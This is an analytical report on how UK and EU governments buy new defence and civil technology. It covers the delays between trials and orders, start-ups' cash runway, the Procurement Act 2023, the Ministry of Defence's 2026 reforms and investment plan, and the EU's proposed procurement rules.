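A trial mainly persuades the user, who is one of four people Hussain says a founder has to convince. The user confirms that the problem is real, a senior officer or official decides whether it is a priority, a budget holder decides whether there is money this year, and a commercial officer decides which contract to use. If each were 70 percent likely to agree, independently of the others, all four would agree only 24 percent of the time.

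### From a good trial to a signature

The budget calendar can cause a long delay even when nobody is being cautious. If a programme settles each year's spending by the Christmas before the financial year starts in April, a trial that ends in January 2027 has missed the plan for 2027/28. The earliest planned money then arrives in April 2028, fifteen months after the trial ended.

Buyers can sometimes purchase more quickly when they have unspent money. In *The relationship between the Government and the defence industry* (2026), Tom Redman, who runs the drone maker Evolve Dynamics, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that orders surge between January and March, as the financial year ends, and then drop. His firm gets a batch order, spends a few months filling it and stands down again. A single batch order doesn't give the product a place in next year's plan.

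A programme also needs a formal requirement stating what the forces need. If the trial began with a promising product, someone still has to write that requirement, and it may describe something the start-up doesn't sell. Robbie Hicks, a former Army officer who co-wrote the Keen guide, says the buying team will already have an answer in mind. Jon Parker of Flyby Technology, another drone maker, told the committee that a requirement that takes more than six weeks to write is out of date. That may be true of drone electronics, but it makes little sense for a submarine.

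Then the product needs approval for everyday use. Engineers can supervise a detector closely during a two-week trial, but an air base that relies on it every night needs the continuing evidence described earlier. The company may also still be waiting for security clearance. The ministry has made test facilities easier to find through an online marketplace, which Singsit (2026) reported in November in *UK MoD launches online portal to speed up defence tech trials*. This should make evidence cheaper to gather, but it doesn't give any programme money to buy the product.

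Finally, the start-up may have to compete again, because a direct award for a prototype doesn't cover supply in quantity. Graham Booth, co-founder of the software company 2iC, told the committee that his firm was already doing a piece of work for the Army when the Army moved the work to a framework that 2iC wasn't on. 2iC had to become a subcontractor to one of the ten or so companies on that framework, and ended up marginalised. Booth says officers tend to pick the framework they know.

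All this takes a long time even when the ministry has both the need and the money. Redman said one contract took 12 to 18 months to sign, while one of similar size through Commercial X, the ministry's fast contracting team, took three to four. Booth had heard from a colleague that 28 people could refuse to sign off a contract. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be 43 percent. Risk aversion plausibly contributes, since each objector avoids a possible mistake and none is held responsible for the delay. Booth said that in 15 years in defence he had never seen anyone consider the risk of doing nothing. All three witnesses run small firms that would gain from faster orders, so their accounts are evidence of how the process looks from outside.

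### How long the money lasts

A hypothetical firm with €3 million in the bank that spends €250,000 a month can operate for 12 months. A trial contract worth €200,000 extends that by about 24 days.

If an order takes 18 months to arrive, the firm needs €4.5 million and runs out of money more than five months before the order comes. It could survive by cutting its spending by 29 percent from the start, to about €178,000 a month, but it doesn't know then how long the wait will be. If it spends normally for six months while officials sound encouraging, it has €1.7 million left for the next twelve and has to cut its spending by 43 percent, probably by dismissing some of the engineers who would have delivered the order.

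The firm still has to cover its costs after it wins the order because, according to Redman, the Ministry of Defence usually pays most of the price on delivery. If delivery takes six months, the firm has to cover 24 months of costs, or €6 million, not counting materials, which leaves it €2.8 million short. Had the contract taken four months to sign, the firm would have needed €2.5 million by delivery and had €700,000 left for materials.

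Bank loans fill little of this gap. Redman had four signed contracts, all with the ministry, but the most that lenders would advance him was £100,000 because they saw a firm with only one customer. His investors covered the rest, and he said that without them the firm might have had to turn down some of the work. RUSI's *Private Capital in UK Defence* also notes the long wait between delivery and payment in defence.

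More investors are now willing to fund young defence firms. Hussain cites an estimate that they put $7.4 billion into such firms in Europe between January and September 2026, nearly triple the total for 2025. But firms without rich backers are still at a disadvantage. The delay between a trial and an order favours companies with cash reserves, which established contractors have whether or not their products are better.

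### How many UK projects reach service

The Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which the ministry launched in December 2016 to find and fund new ideas, has the longest UK record. In its strategy for 2024–26, DASA said it had put £285 million into 1,519 projects, of which 43 (2.8 percent) were providing new or improved capabilities to defence and security.

This is a poor measure of conversion. DASA didn't define a "new or improved capability", so the 43 could include anything from a small police purchase to a product in use across the Army. Many of the projects were also too recent to have led to anything. DASA's *Annual Review 2021-22* lists 1,065 projects agreed by March 2022. If all 43 successes came from these older projects, their success rate would be about 4 percent. The same review lists 15 companies "making impact", one of them twice.

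By the end of January 2026 DASA had funded 1,715 projects, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026). The ministry retired the DASA name two days later and moved its work into UKDI. Neither body seems to have published an updated count of products in service. UK Defence Innovation's *Defence and Security Accelerator funding* (2017), a data series with updates into 2026, lists who received trial money in each financial year but doesn't show which of them later got an order.

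DASA's *Defence and Security Accelerator Growth Impact Report 2025* (2025) covers 461 small firms that DASA has supported, of which 107 later raised a total of £592 million from investors. Osler Diagnostics, which makes a device for testing for disease, accounts for £109 million of that. The firms also added 1,842 jobs, but the analysis has no comparison group, a limitation stated in the report, so they might have grown without DASA. A firm can also attract investors and hire staff without selling anything to the armed forces. DASA was still judging companies by growth, revenue and investment when a minister described its tracking of about 300 of them in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025).

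Some projects do reach service. UK Defence Innovation's *UKDI DASA Regional Case Studies* describes Sentinel, a company that received early DASA funding in 2020 and a loan in 2022. Sentinel's filters, which protect soldiers' eyes from lasers, are now part of the KS1 rifles entering service through the Hunter programme. The filters could go into a rifle that the forces were already buying, so Sentinel didn't have to persuade anyone to create a new programme.

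### EU defence projects

The European Defence Fund, the EU's €7.3 billion programme for defence research and development from 2021 to 2027, has not run long enough to show how many of its projects lead to orders. The European Commission's *The European Defence Fund* (2025) reported 162 projects under way and none finished as of June 2025. The first had started only in early 2023.

More than half of the projects in the European Defence Industrial Development Programme, a forerunner of the European Defence Fund, continued under the fund. The Commission says this kind of continuity has rescued several projects from the valley of death. But the fund gave those projects more development money, and the Commission itself says the fund will succeed only if member states buy the results. Half of the countries it consulted said they were already buying results of the fund or its forerunners, or were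 likely to soon. The other half thought it was too early to tell. Because the first answer combines actual and likely purchases, it doesn't show how many purchases have been made.

The EU's own arrangements separate the two budgets, since Brussels pays for much of the development and national ministries decide whether to buy. Development projects have to show that member states or other sources will cover the remaining costs, a requirement meant partly to commit those states to using the result. Yet some projects lacked this money several years after they started, often because governments couldn't agree on the terms or on who would have rights to use the product. *EDF 2.0*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, adds that annual budgeting stops the European Defence Fund from making binding commitments beyond one year.

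The European Defence Fund will be hard to judge even when its projects finish. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025) says the fund's indicators have neither starting values nor targets, and that secrecy makes it difficult to report effects on the firms. Similarly, the European Court of Auditors concluded that most projects in an earlier €90 million pilot were still running when the fund began, which limited what could be learned from them, according to an abstract reproduced by European Sources Online. The auditors asked for a long-term strategy to get the technology used.

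The Commission does name a few products in use. Ukrainian forces use a ground robot whose autonomy an EU project helped to develop, and software for surveillance and threat recognition. Belgium and the Netherlands are fitting mine-hunting systems from two projects to a class of 12 ships they ordered together. As with Sentinel's filters, the ships already had a budget. The Commission and UKDI chose their own examples, so these don't show how common this route is, but they are consistent with the account of two separate budgets.

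### Civil AI pilots

Civil departments face a similar gap. A model that spots errors in benefit claims may do well on 2,000 claims that staff copied out for a pilot, but to use it every day, the department must connect it to the old system that holds the rest. If the pilot cost £100,000 and the connection costs £2 million, the pilot's sponsor may not be able to approve the larger sum. The savings may be a few minutes of staff time in each of several hundred offices, which no manager can use to fund the connection.

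UK auditors and MPs have found many AI pilots but little wide use. In a National Audit Office survey published in 2024, 37 percent of 87 public bodies were using AI and 70 percent were piloting or planning it. The groups overlap and some pilots may have been new, so the difference isn't a failure rate. In 2025 the Public Accounts Committee found few examples of successful adoption at scale, and no systematic way to gather what departments had learned from pilots. The old systems and staff shortages described earlier would make a good pilot hard to extend, but they don't explain why any particular pilot stopped. A department that stops a pilot because the model is wrong too often has used the pilot properly.

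### Most trials should end

A trial is a cheap way to find out that a product doesn't work, so a ministry that ordered everything it tested would be either buying bad products or testing only safe ones. Suppose it tests 100 products. Thirty work as promised, and 12 of those improve on what the forces already have by enough to justify the cost of switching. The right conversion rate from trial to order is then 12 percent. The ministry would waste money on 18 products if it ordered all 30, and would miss nine worth buying if it ordered only three.

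DASA's low figure could therefore be reasonable. DASA funded ideas at every stage of development, and early research shouldn't be expected to lead to equipment as often as a finished product does. Some firms also aren't ready to supply an army. *Delivering DSIS one year on*, a government progress report on its defence industrial strategy, said many of the suppliers weren't mature enough as businesses to commercialise their ideas. That explanation may be partly circular, though, because suppliers usually mature by winning orders.

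The conversion rate also depends on how selective the funder is at the start. Booth told the Lords committee that DASA boasted of rejecting 90 percent of good bids, and he wants it to try anything credible. DASA's own figures for 2021/22 show a lower rejection rate, as it funded 167 of the 761 proposals it assessed, or 22 percent. Following Booth's advice would probably have lowered DASA's conversion rate, even if it had brought more useful products to the forces.

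A better measure would be the share of successful trials that led to an order within, say, two years, counting a trial as successful only if it met a standard agreed in advance. The published figures don't show how many of DASA's 1,519 projects met such a standard. If 5 percent did, its 43 successes would be more than half of them, which would be impressive. If 50 percent did, the 43 would be about 6 percent, and the ministry would be failing to buy many good products.

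A fair comparison would use projects at a similar stage of development that have had as long to find a buyer. The US Defense Innovation Unit's record, for instance, covers prototypes built for a military customer, so comparing it with all of DASA's projects would be unfair to DASA. Better UK evidence, at least for drones, may come from a National Audit Office study of how the military buys them, which the office's *Science and innovation* page lists for spring 2027.

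Conversion rates also don't measure how long firms wait for an answer. If the ministry turns down the firm in the cash example three months after it wins the trial contract, the firm has €2.45 million left, nearly ten months' spending, and can look for another customer. If the ministry refuses after twelve months, the firm has €200,000 left. DASA's strategy for 2024–26 planned pilot competitions in which officials would identify a route to purchase before designing the contest. Setting a date for the decision as well would be a small burden on the ministry, and would let a firm with an unwanted product find out while it could still do something else.

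## How does the UK buy new technology, and what has it changed?

A start-up whose detector does well in a trial usually has to compete again before the Ministry of Defence can order it in quantity. Since February 2025, UK law has let buyers avoid this by covering the trial and the order in one competition, and analysts have already counted buyers' use of the law in its first year. The ministry added its own reforms in April 2026, but most of what it has published about them is still targets, such as signing contracts faster and spending more on new technology.

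### One competition from prototype to order

The *Procurement Act 2023* calls a competition that the buyer designs for itself a competitive flexible procedure. The process must be proportionate to the contract's nature, complexity and cost. The ministry could use one to buy the air-base detector like this:

1. It talks to suppliers and learns roughly what false-alarm rate is possible near gulls and helicopters.
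2. It publishes a tender notice describing each round, how it will cut the number of bidders, and whether the award criteria may change.
3. It invites first tenders from anyone.
4. It chooses four firms to run their detectors at the base for a month.
5. It refines the award criteria, perhaps giving more weight to false alarms at dawn, when the gulls are busiest.
6. It invites final tenders, chooses a winner, waits out the standstill and signs a contract for the full four years.

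The government's training manual for buyers, *Module 4* (2024), recommends this kind of process for innovative products, because an early check of the bidders could shut out good firms before the buyer has seen what they sell. It also suggests using the procedure for research and development when the buyer wants to purchase the end result without starting a new procurement. Buyers can pay firms to take part if the tender requires costly development. The unpaid trials that founders complain about are therefore a choice buyers make, at least where the work is expensive enough to qualify for payment.

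The Act still limits how the ministry can use what it learns. Suppose its award criteria allow one false alarm a day, and it drops a firm whose detector gives two. If the trial then shows that no remaining firm can meet that limit, the ministry can't raise it to two, because the firm it dropped would have met the new one. A buyer who expects to learn a lot should therefore drop few firms before the trial. At £30,000 a firm, testing eight detectors instead of four would cost an extra £120,000, or 6 percent of the £2 million budget.

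The ministry also cannot admit a firm that missed the first round. That matters little for an office building, but a better detector could easily appear during a year-long competition.

The procedure also takes time. The manual gives minimum periods of 25 days for requests to take part and 25 days for tenders, or 30 if the buyer does not publish all the documents at once. With a month's trial and two weeks for firms to update their bids, the air-base competition would take at least 94 days, not counting bid assessment and the standstill. Without the request stage, as in the example, it would take at least 69 days. If the ministry has announced the purchase far enough ahead in a planned procurement notice, it can cut the tender period to 10 days and the total to 54.

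### What buyers have done with the freedom

Estimates of how often buyers use the flexible procedure range from about 6 to 20 percent, mostly because analysts count different things. Shanbhag's *Procurement Act 2023: An Impact Review* (2026), published by PUBLIC, a firm that advises public bodies, puts the share at 5.8 percent of all procurements, including small ones. *The UK Procurement Act one year on* (2026), from Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that promotes open procurement data, puts it at almost 15 percent of tender notices. Ben Pollard's *One Year of the Procurement Act* (2026), which uses data from his employer, Tussell, covers only larger contracts and puts it at one in five.

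By value, flexible contracts make up over 35 percent of the total, according to Open Contracting Partnership, which makes the average one about three times as large as other contracts. Buyers are therefore mostly using the procedure for contracts that start-ups are least able to deliver alone. Construction is the most common category, ahead of business services and IT. Many of these competitions may involve nothing new, because buyers can also use the procedure to shortlist bidders for routine purchases, much as they could under the old rules.

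Some buyers have been more inventive. In 2025 HMRC, the tax authority, asked bidders for ideas on closing the gap between the tax people owe and the tax they pay. Shanbhag reports that firms sent in five-minute video pitches and joined technical workshops. Newport City Council invited shortlisted tree surgeons to show their pruning on site and gave long-term contracts to the best. Young firms with no references can do well in such tests, which don't require an unusual budget. Officials told Shanbhag that many of them had struggled with the new freedom, and most of its heavy users are central departments with specialist staff.

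That is consistent with Uyarra's argument that skills and confidence hold buyers back more than the rules do. A comparison of English councils by Open Contracting Partnership also fits this argument. Small contracts awarded without competition made up 95 percent of Bristol's published tenders, but under 30 percent of Leeds's. Part of the gap could come from what each council chooses to publish, but the law is unlikely to explain the rest, because both councils work under the same Act.

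Buyers now commonly talk to potential suppliers before opening a competition, and publish more than 600 notices of such talks a month. Competitions that followed a notice attracted 4.7 bids on average, compared with 3.8 for the others, though buyers may be more likely to hold talks about contracts that would attract more bidders anyway. Small firms' share of the winners was almost the same, at 63 percent with a notice and 61 percent without.

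Start-ups struggle to know which talks will lead to a sale. Shanbhag found that 32 percent of market engagement notices had reached the tender stage after a year. Many of the rest are probably still in progress, since the average procurement in 2021–23 took 358 days from planning to award. On that average, a firm that joined the talks with twelve months of cash would have about a week's worth left when it won the contract.

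Some first-year figures suggest that competition has increased. According to Open Contracting Partnership, the share of procedures without competition fell from 53 percent in March 2025 to 34 percent in February 2026, and the share of lots with a single bid fell from about 21 to 16 percent. At least one SME won in 61 percent of open tenders, but in only 36 percent of direct awards. The SME figures cover firms of any age, so they don't show whether start-ups gained. The organisation describes its analysis as a best effort with imperfect data, and discloses that it has a subcontract to improve the government's procurement website.

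The law has not made bidding feel easier. Hill Dickinson, a law firm, held two webinars with more than 270 bidders and buyers, who described growing complexity and a slower process (*One year on*, 2026). The firm attributes the slowness to the change of system. If so, it should ease as buyers reuse processes they have already designed.

It will take longer to learn whether flexible competitions lead to better purchases. Only 4.7 percent of contracts in the Open Contracting Partnership data include performance measures, and the first notice rating a supplier against its targets appeared at the end of February 2026.

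### Buying without a competition

The direct award for prototypes covers only products that a firm designs or develops at the buyer's request. A start-up that has already built its detector with investors' money may therefore not qualify, while a rival that has built nothing could. The ministry could get round this by asking the start-up to develop a version for air bases.

A firm could also move from trial to order on another ground. A buyer that awards a contract by competition may buy similar goods from the same supplier within about five years without a new competition, if it stated that intention in the original tender documents. But the first contract has to be a public contract, meaning one above the legal threshold, and the £300,000 detector trial is below the threshold for defence. A ministry that wanted to use this route would have to run a larger trial, with a full competition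 at the start. It would also have to think about the eventual order before the trial began, as DASA promised to do in its last strategy.

Defence buyers have extra freedom. The ministry may make a direct award when that is necessary to maintain or enhance the armed forces' effectiveness. The government's guidance on *Defence and Security Contracts* (2025) requires Cabinet Office approval only for such awards above £20 million, well over the start-up's £1.5 million contract. However, the Act doesn't allow these awards for purchases that count as defence contracts only because they are relevant to the forces' effectiveness. The guidance gives the example of a drone designed for the civil market. Detection software that the start-up also sells to airports might be excluded too, unless the firm adapted it for military use.

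The ministry may also change an existing defence contract to take advantage of new technology, without publishing a notice of the change. This suits AI, because the start-up could replace its model without a new procurement as drones evolve. It helps incumbents at least as much, because a large contractor that already runs the base's radar could add AI detection to its contract, and the start-up might never learn that the ministry wanted it.

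The Act therefore gives defence buyers several legal ways to buy quickly from a start-up if they want to, and similar ways to stay with an existing supplier. About half of the ministry's new contracts still involve no competition.

### The ministry's new timetable

The ministry's traditional method of buying equipment is called CADMID, after its six stages: concept, assessment, demonstration, manufacture, in-service and disposal. Officials settle the design, then approve the large spending before manufacture. This makes sense for a frigate, because changing the hull after the steel has been cut is very expensive. But a drone detector needs a new version every few months, so it has no comparable manufacturing stage, and the ministry would be approving a design that will soon be out of date.

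The ministry had already tried to loosen this in 2024, with a model that allowed for buying in repeated small steps. On 1 April 2026 it went further and split its purchases into three segments, each with its own target. The UK Defence Journal reports the figures from a written answer by Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry:

| Segment | Examples | Previous average | Target |
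|---|---|---|---|
| Major platforms | Ships, tanks, aircraft | 6 years | 2 years |
| Modular upgrades | Sensors, weapons, communications | 3 years | 1 year |
| Rapid commercial exploitation | Drones, software, AI | Not given | 3 months |

The three-month target is the most relevant one, but it is the hardest to judge because it has no baseline. CSIS compares it with a previous average of 6.5 years, but that average is for contracts worth more than £20 million, which must include many ships and vehicles. Buying £1.5 million of software did not take that long. The experience of Redman, the drone maker whose quickest contract went through Commercial X in three to four months, is probably a better guide. On that evidence, meeting the target would mean the whole ministry working at the speed its best team had already reached, which would still be a big improvement.

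For major platforms, procurement time runs from when the ministry commissions the work to when it signs the first contract. An office under pressure could shorten its average without delivering anything sooner, by spending longer on the requirement before the official start or by signing a small design contract early. For a start-up, the important date is the first payment. If a contract takes three months to sign and pays on delivery nine months later, the start-up still goes a year without income.

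The ministry has shown it can be quick. Helen Bates, who leads the change, gives three examples in *Desider* (2026), the magazine of the ministry's buying arm, Defence Equipment & Support. The first DragonFire laser weapon should be on a warship in 2027, five years earlier than forecast. The ministry took five months to set up a hypersonic missile framework with 124 companies. Project ASGARD, the Army's programme for faster targeting decisions, took three months to produce a working product for training soldiers.

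All three began before the new model, so they show what the ministry could already do when a project had strong backing. Buying quickly doesn't necessarily favour new firms. The £316 million DragonFire contract went to MBDA, one of the ministry's largest suppliers, though more than half of the 124 companies on the missile framework are SMEs.

The ministry is also grouping its programmes into portfolios that cut across the Army, Navy and Air Force, a less publicised change that may do more for products stuck between a trial and an order. Richard Smart, who runs the new system, writes in the same issue of *Desider* that each portfolio director will be able to move money between programmes as threats and technology change. The people running the air base's radar programme have no reason to give up money for a start-up's software, but a director responsible for both could decide that the software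 was the better buy. Directors will also have to fit their plans to the available budget, so in a tight year they may use the same power to make cuts.

### The money

The government published its long-delayed Defence Investment Plan on 30 June 2026. It covers £298 billion of spending over four years, including £15 billion of new money. The table shows some of the main items, which may overlap. Most of the figures come from the Prime Minister's Office's *£15 billion new funding boost to transform Armed Forces* (2026), and the figure for UK Defence Innovation comes from CSIS.

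| Item | Four-year amount | Share of £298bn |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear deterrent | Over £63bn | 21% |
| Munitions and weapons | £11bn | 3.7% |
| Future combat aircraft | Over £8bn | 2.7% |
| Drones | Over £5bn | 1.7% |
| Digital targeting network | Nearly £2bn | 0.7% |
| UK Defence Innovation | £1.6bn | 0.5% |
| Air, drone and missile defence | £790m | 0.3% |
| Rapid AI Delivery taskforce | £100m | 0.03% |

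The £1.6 billion for UK Defence Innovation is £400 million a year, the budget the government had already announced, so the plan seems to protect that money rather than add to it. This protection is still useful, because it is easy to take money from innovation budgets when a submarine programme runs late.

The drone money is three times as large and could matter more to start-ups because it is meant to equip the forces. It includes £650 million for cheap, expendable drones and ground vehicles. The air-base detector would probably fall under the £790 million for air, drone and missile defence, where it would compete for funding with radars, missile upgrades and a new operations centre.

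The plan also includes £900 million "to drive efficiency and reform procurement", but not all of it is for fixing the UK's buying system. Of this, £400 million is the UK's first contribution to the Multilateral Defence Mechanism, a planned international bank for pooling arms orders. The other £500 million is a productivity fund covering AI and workforce changes. Some of that may be used to train or replace buying staff, but the announcement doesn't give an amount.

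The ministry also aims to spend at least 10 percent of its equipment procurement budget on novel technologies each year, according to *Application of the Procurement Act 2023 to the Defence Sector*, a guide by the law firm CMS. Bruegel's figures imply that UK equipment spending averaged roughly €23 billion a year from 2020 to 2025. Ten percent of that would be around £2 billion, or five times UK Defence Innovation's budget, so the ministry can meet the target only if its ordinary equipment programmes buy new technology too. If they did, technology that succeeded in trials would have a route into those programmes.

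The target, however, applies to the technology, not the supplier. A laser counts as novel whether it comes from MBDA or a start-up, so the ministry could reach 10 percent without buying from any new suppliers. It could also reach the target by labelling generously, since most new equipment now contains some software that a programme manager could call novel. Both would be much harder to do unnoticed if the ministry published a list of what it counted, with each supplier's age.

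It is also unclear whether the government can afford the plan. On 1 December 2026 it launched a strategy to attract private investment into defence. The Straits Times' *Britain vows more agile military procurement as seeks private finance* (2026) reports that the plan is now likely to cost more than £298 billion, and that the government has delayed explaining how it will cover the shortfall. If the government has to make cuts, it could drop an unsigned drone contract much more easily than a submarine under construction.

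At the launch, the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, promised to replace a "complacent peacetime model" of procurement. His ministry pointed to £16 billion of private investment in the sector in 2026. Most of that can't have gone to start-ups, because young defence firms across Europe raised only about $7.4 billion in the first nine months of the year. The £16 billion probably includes investments such as the £200 million that Ukrspecsystems, a Ukrainian drone maker founded in 2014, is putting into a factory and test site in Suffolk.

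Private money helps a start-up survive while it waits for an order, but it doesn't make the order come sooner. Craig Beddis, who runs the defence simulation firm Hadean, said in June that "capital follows contracts". If he is right, a finance strategy will do little for small firms until the ministry starts signing contracts.

### Results and doubts

The clearest result for AI so far is the Army's £900 million framework for decision-support software, part of the ASGARD programme. An equal split would give each of its 26 suppliers about £35 million, enough to transform most of the small firms on it, but the actual split will depend on the orders.

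The ministry has also counted more than 300 procurements since March 2025 in which teams chose one or more of its six "commercial pathways", ready-made contracting methods that use the Act's flexibility. If the ministry has kept signing contracts at its 2024/25 rate, 300 would be less than a tenth of the total since then, though one procurement can lead to several contracts. The teams chose the pathways themselves, so they probably needed the least encouragement to use new methods. The minister's answer did not include contract times achieved since April.

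Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced the Rapid AI Delivery taskforce in June 2026 to get AI tools to the forces quickly. One of its first partners is Rowden, a British engineering firm. Coulter (2026), in *Can the UK roll out military AI at startup speed?*, reports that Rowden had recently received £25 million from the National Wealth Fund, a state investor. This was an investment in the company, not an order for its products, so it doesn't show whether the ministry has become a better customer.

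The founders and investors Coulter interviewed liked the taskforce's aim but doubted the procurement system beneath it. Andy Bloxham of the investment firm Foresight Group called the taskforce a credible attempt to work at the speed of software, on top of a system never designed for it. Beddis said the ministry couldn't match users who had a real need with funding, and objected to its reliance on free trials. Hadean sells to the American defence department, and Beddis said start-ups have to follow the money. All the interviewees would gain from quicker British contracts, but Beddis's complaint about funding matches the split between trial and equipment budgets that other suppliers describe.

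In June, foreign companies on a UK tour organised around Brave1, Ukraine's state programme for defence start-ups, also complained that British regulations were holding back rearmament, according to *UK regs undermine rearmament, say Brave1 business leaders* (Hill, 2026).

The three-month target also does not, by itself, make officials or ministers accept more risk. Shortly before the new model began, Army Technology, a trade publication, noted that the ministry was having a ballistic missile, Nightfall, built for Ukraine but had declined to buy it for British forces. Pollard said the missile was too "high risk", which the publication found hard to reconcile with the promised appetite for risk. One refusal is weak evidence, and there is a reasonable explanation for it. Ukraine is under attack now, so an unreliable missile may be far better than none, while British forces can wait for a more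 dependable one. But the same reasoning would justify waiting for nearly any new product in peacetime.

Delays to the investment plan did more obvious harm. The government first promised it for summer 2025, then for the end of that year, then for March 2026. When the three segments started work on 1 April, buyers had new deadlines for signing contracts but no published plan of what they could afford to buy. In October, months after the plan appeared, Army Technology's *The UK Defence Investment Plan remains unclear* (2026) still criticised it.

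Mike Martin, a Liberal Democrat MP on the Commons Defence Committee, meets one or two small firms a week. In Forces News' *Lack of MOD procurement reform absolutely influenced defence spending, says MP* (October 2026), he says a firm typically joins a framework that runs late, waits for a competition that also runs late, and after several years has spent £100,000 without getting an order. If the drone start-up spent that much on each attempt and won one in five, every win would cost it £500,000, a third of its £1.5 million contract. A prime contractor has a permanent bidding team and can spread the cost over much larger sales. Martin says many firms have left the UK or looked for customers abroad, though firms that go to see an MP are likely to be the unhappiest.

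The ministry replies to such criticism that it now matches the buying process to the purchase, with shorter processes for simpler products, and that its fast projects prove the approach works. Both points are fair, but neither answers Martin's complaint about the time before a competition opens. Some of that delay may continue. In August the ministry announced a £1.9 billion requirement under the new model, to run from 2028 to 2037, and promised details of the competition by early 2027. It is considering frameworks with several suppliers. Unless these reopen regularly, a firm founded in 2029 could wait eight years to join one. The government's own defence guidance warns that very long frameworks can stifle innovation in fast-changing markets.

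Martin would give the ministry more money only in return for radical reform. That would put pressure on officials that targets alone don't. But if the Treasury held back funds until the ministry had changed, small firms waiting for orders would be among the first to run out of cash.

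## What do EU rules allow, and what would the 2026 proposals change?

Since 2025, British buyers have been able to cover a trial and an order in one competition. EU buyers have had a procedure for this since 2014, but few use it. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing it, along with nearly all the EU's other civil procurement rules. Defence ministries buy under separate rules, which the EU simplified in October 2026.

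### What buyers can already do

A civil buyer that can't write a specification can hold a competitive dialogue. It describes its needs, normally picks at least three firms, discusses possible solutions with each and then asks for final offers. A city might do this if it knows which junctions are congested but not whether to buy cameras, new signals or an app for bus drivers. The talks usually end before anyone has built anything, so they are better for choosing between known technologies than for finding out whether a new one works.

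An innovation partnership combines research and purchase in one contract. A buyer can use one only if it needs something it can't already get on the market. It chooses one or more firms, pays them in stages and can drop a firm after any stage if it reserved that right at the start. It can buy the finished product without a new competition, provided the product meets the agreed performance level and stays within the agreed maximum cost.

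That condition is awkward for AI because nobody knows at the start how well the product will work. Suppose a hospital agrees to buy software that cuts missed appointments by 30 percent for at most €400,000 a year. If the software cuts them by only 25 percent but at half the price, it may well be worth buying, but the partnership doesn't cover it. The hospital would have to start a new purchase, perhaps two years after the first. It could set a looser target, but then it would have less reason to refuse a mediocre product.

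Pre-commercial procurement, in which competing firms do research in stages, has no EU law of its own. The 2014 directive covers research services only if the buyer alone gets the benefits and pays the whole cost, as the European Commission explains in its Innovation Act proposal. In pre-commercial procurement the firms keep the rights to what they invent, so the directive doesn't apply. Buyers rely instead on principles the Commission published in 2007. They also have to make sure that paying a firm for research it will own doesn't count as illegal state aid.

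Defence buyers work under the 2009 directive, which lets them routinely negotiate with bidders. They can also award a contract directly to one firm, without publishing a notice, for research services or for a product made purely for research and development. As in UK law, this exception doesn't cover production in quantity.

A government buying arms can avoid the directives entirely by using the treaty exemption in Article 346. The exemption applies to products on a list that governments drew up in 1958, and the EU's Court of Justice reads it narrowly. In a 2012 case about a turntable the Finnish armed forces wanted for electromagnetic measurements, the court held that a product with civil uses qualifies only if its own characteristics make it specifically military. A fighter aircraft easily meets that test, but a drone detector also sold to airports might not. The exemption is therefore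 easiest to use for the products that established contractors make.

| Route | Status | Main condition | Includes buying in quantity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dialogue | In force | Buyer can't specify the answer, or must adapt what exists | Yes |
| Innovation partnership | In force | Nothing on the market meets the need | Yes, if the product meets agreed performance and cost |
| Pre-commercial procurement | In force | The need calls for research | No |
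| Innovation procedure | Proposed | The solution isn't on the market yet | Yes |
| Innovation Act research rules | Proposed | The need calls for research | Small quantities only |

### Why buyers rarely use the innovation routes

Research and development makes up about 0.6 percent of public procurement in the EU, and pre-commercial procurement is only part of that. The European Commission's 2025 evaluation of the three civil directives found a heavy administrative burden, legal uncertainty and little use of procurement for wider goals.

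SPRIND (2025), the German government's agency for breakthrough innovation, calls the current EU directives too rigid, risk-averse and bureaucratic for buying innovation. It blames the paperwork, the limits on changing a contract and the professional risk to officials. It wants the EU to exempt strategic purchases in a few priority technologies. SPRIND pays firms to develop new technology, so it would gain from looser rules, but it knows the current ones from experience.

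Buyers may rarely use innovation partnerships simply because they seldom need them. The European Commission expects a planned digital marketplace to save each buyer €4,700 a year, or €700 per procedure, which implies that the average buyer runs about seven procedures a year. If one procedure in 500 suited an innovation partnership, the average buyer would run one about every 75 years. Large national agencies buy far more often, but a small town has little reason to learn a procedure it may never need, and an official there who tries it has no experienced colleague to ask.

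In *EU Innovation Act*, a comment for the German think tank cep, Wolf expects many municipal buyers to struggle without outside help. He argues that buying a product nobody has yet sold carries a fundamentally different kind of risk, and recommends voluntary platforms where buyers pool expertise and money.

Pooling budgets can help even if officials stay just as cautious. Suppose ten towns each have €500,000 to spend on an unproven product with a 30 percent chance of working. A town that puts its whole budget into one project has a 70 percent chance of getting nothing. If the towns fund ten such projects together and share the results, the chance that all ten fail is under 3 percent, assuming the projects succeed or fail independently. However, the towns would have to agree on what they want, which can take longer than the research.

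### The Public Procurement Act

The proposal of 9 September 2026 would replace the EU's three civil procurement directives with a single regulation. Unlike directives, regulations apply directly, so a Portuguese firm bidding in Finland would face the same rules as at home. The regulation would also absorb procurement clauses from more than a dozen other EU laws.

One of the 2026 proposals would cut the number of procurement procedures from five to three. According to Loyens & Loeff, buyers could use each with or without selection criteria, and with or without negotiation.

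Under the 2026 proposals, the open procedure would be the normal one. Any firm could submit a first tender, and the buyer could then negotiate. Today a civil buyer generally needs a reason listed in the rules to negotiate, such as a complex contract or a product that needs adapting. For a start-up with a finished product, wider negotiation may matter more than the new procedure for innovation, because the firm could explain an unfamiliar product and correct its offer.

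The dynamic procedure is for repeat purchases. Firms could join a pool at any time while it runs, and the buyer would invite them to tender for each contract. If a call attracted too many firms, the buyer would choose among them at random. This gives newcomers a better chance than a ranking by past contracts, under which they might never be invited. If a pool has 40 firms and the buyer draws ten for each contract, a new firm has a 25 percent chance of an invitation each time and a 90 percent chance of at least one over eight contracts.

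The innovation procedure would replace the innovation partnership. The new procedure is for solutions that aren't yet on the market, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic Public Procurement rules*.

Buyers would also be able to increase a contract's value by up to 15 percent after signing it, without a new procedure. The comparable limit today for goods and services is 10 percent, and the increase must also stay below the value at which EU rules apply. On a €2 million contract for booking software, the hospital could add €300,000 of work instead of €200,000. That would help if the model needed more retraining than expected, although it would help an incumbent supplier just as much.

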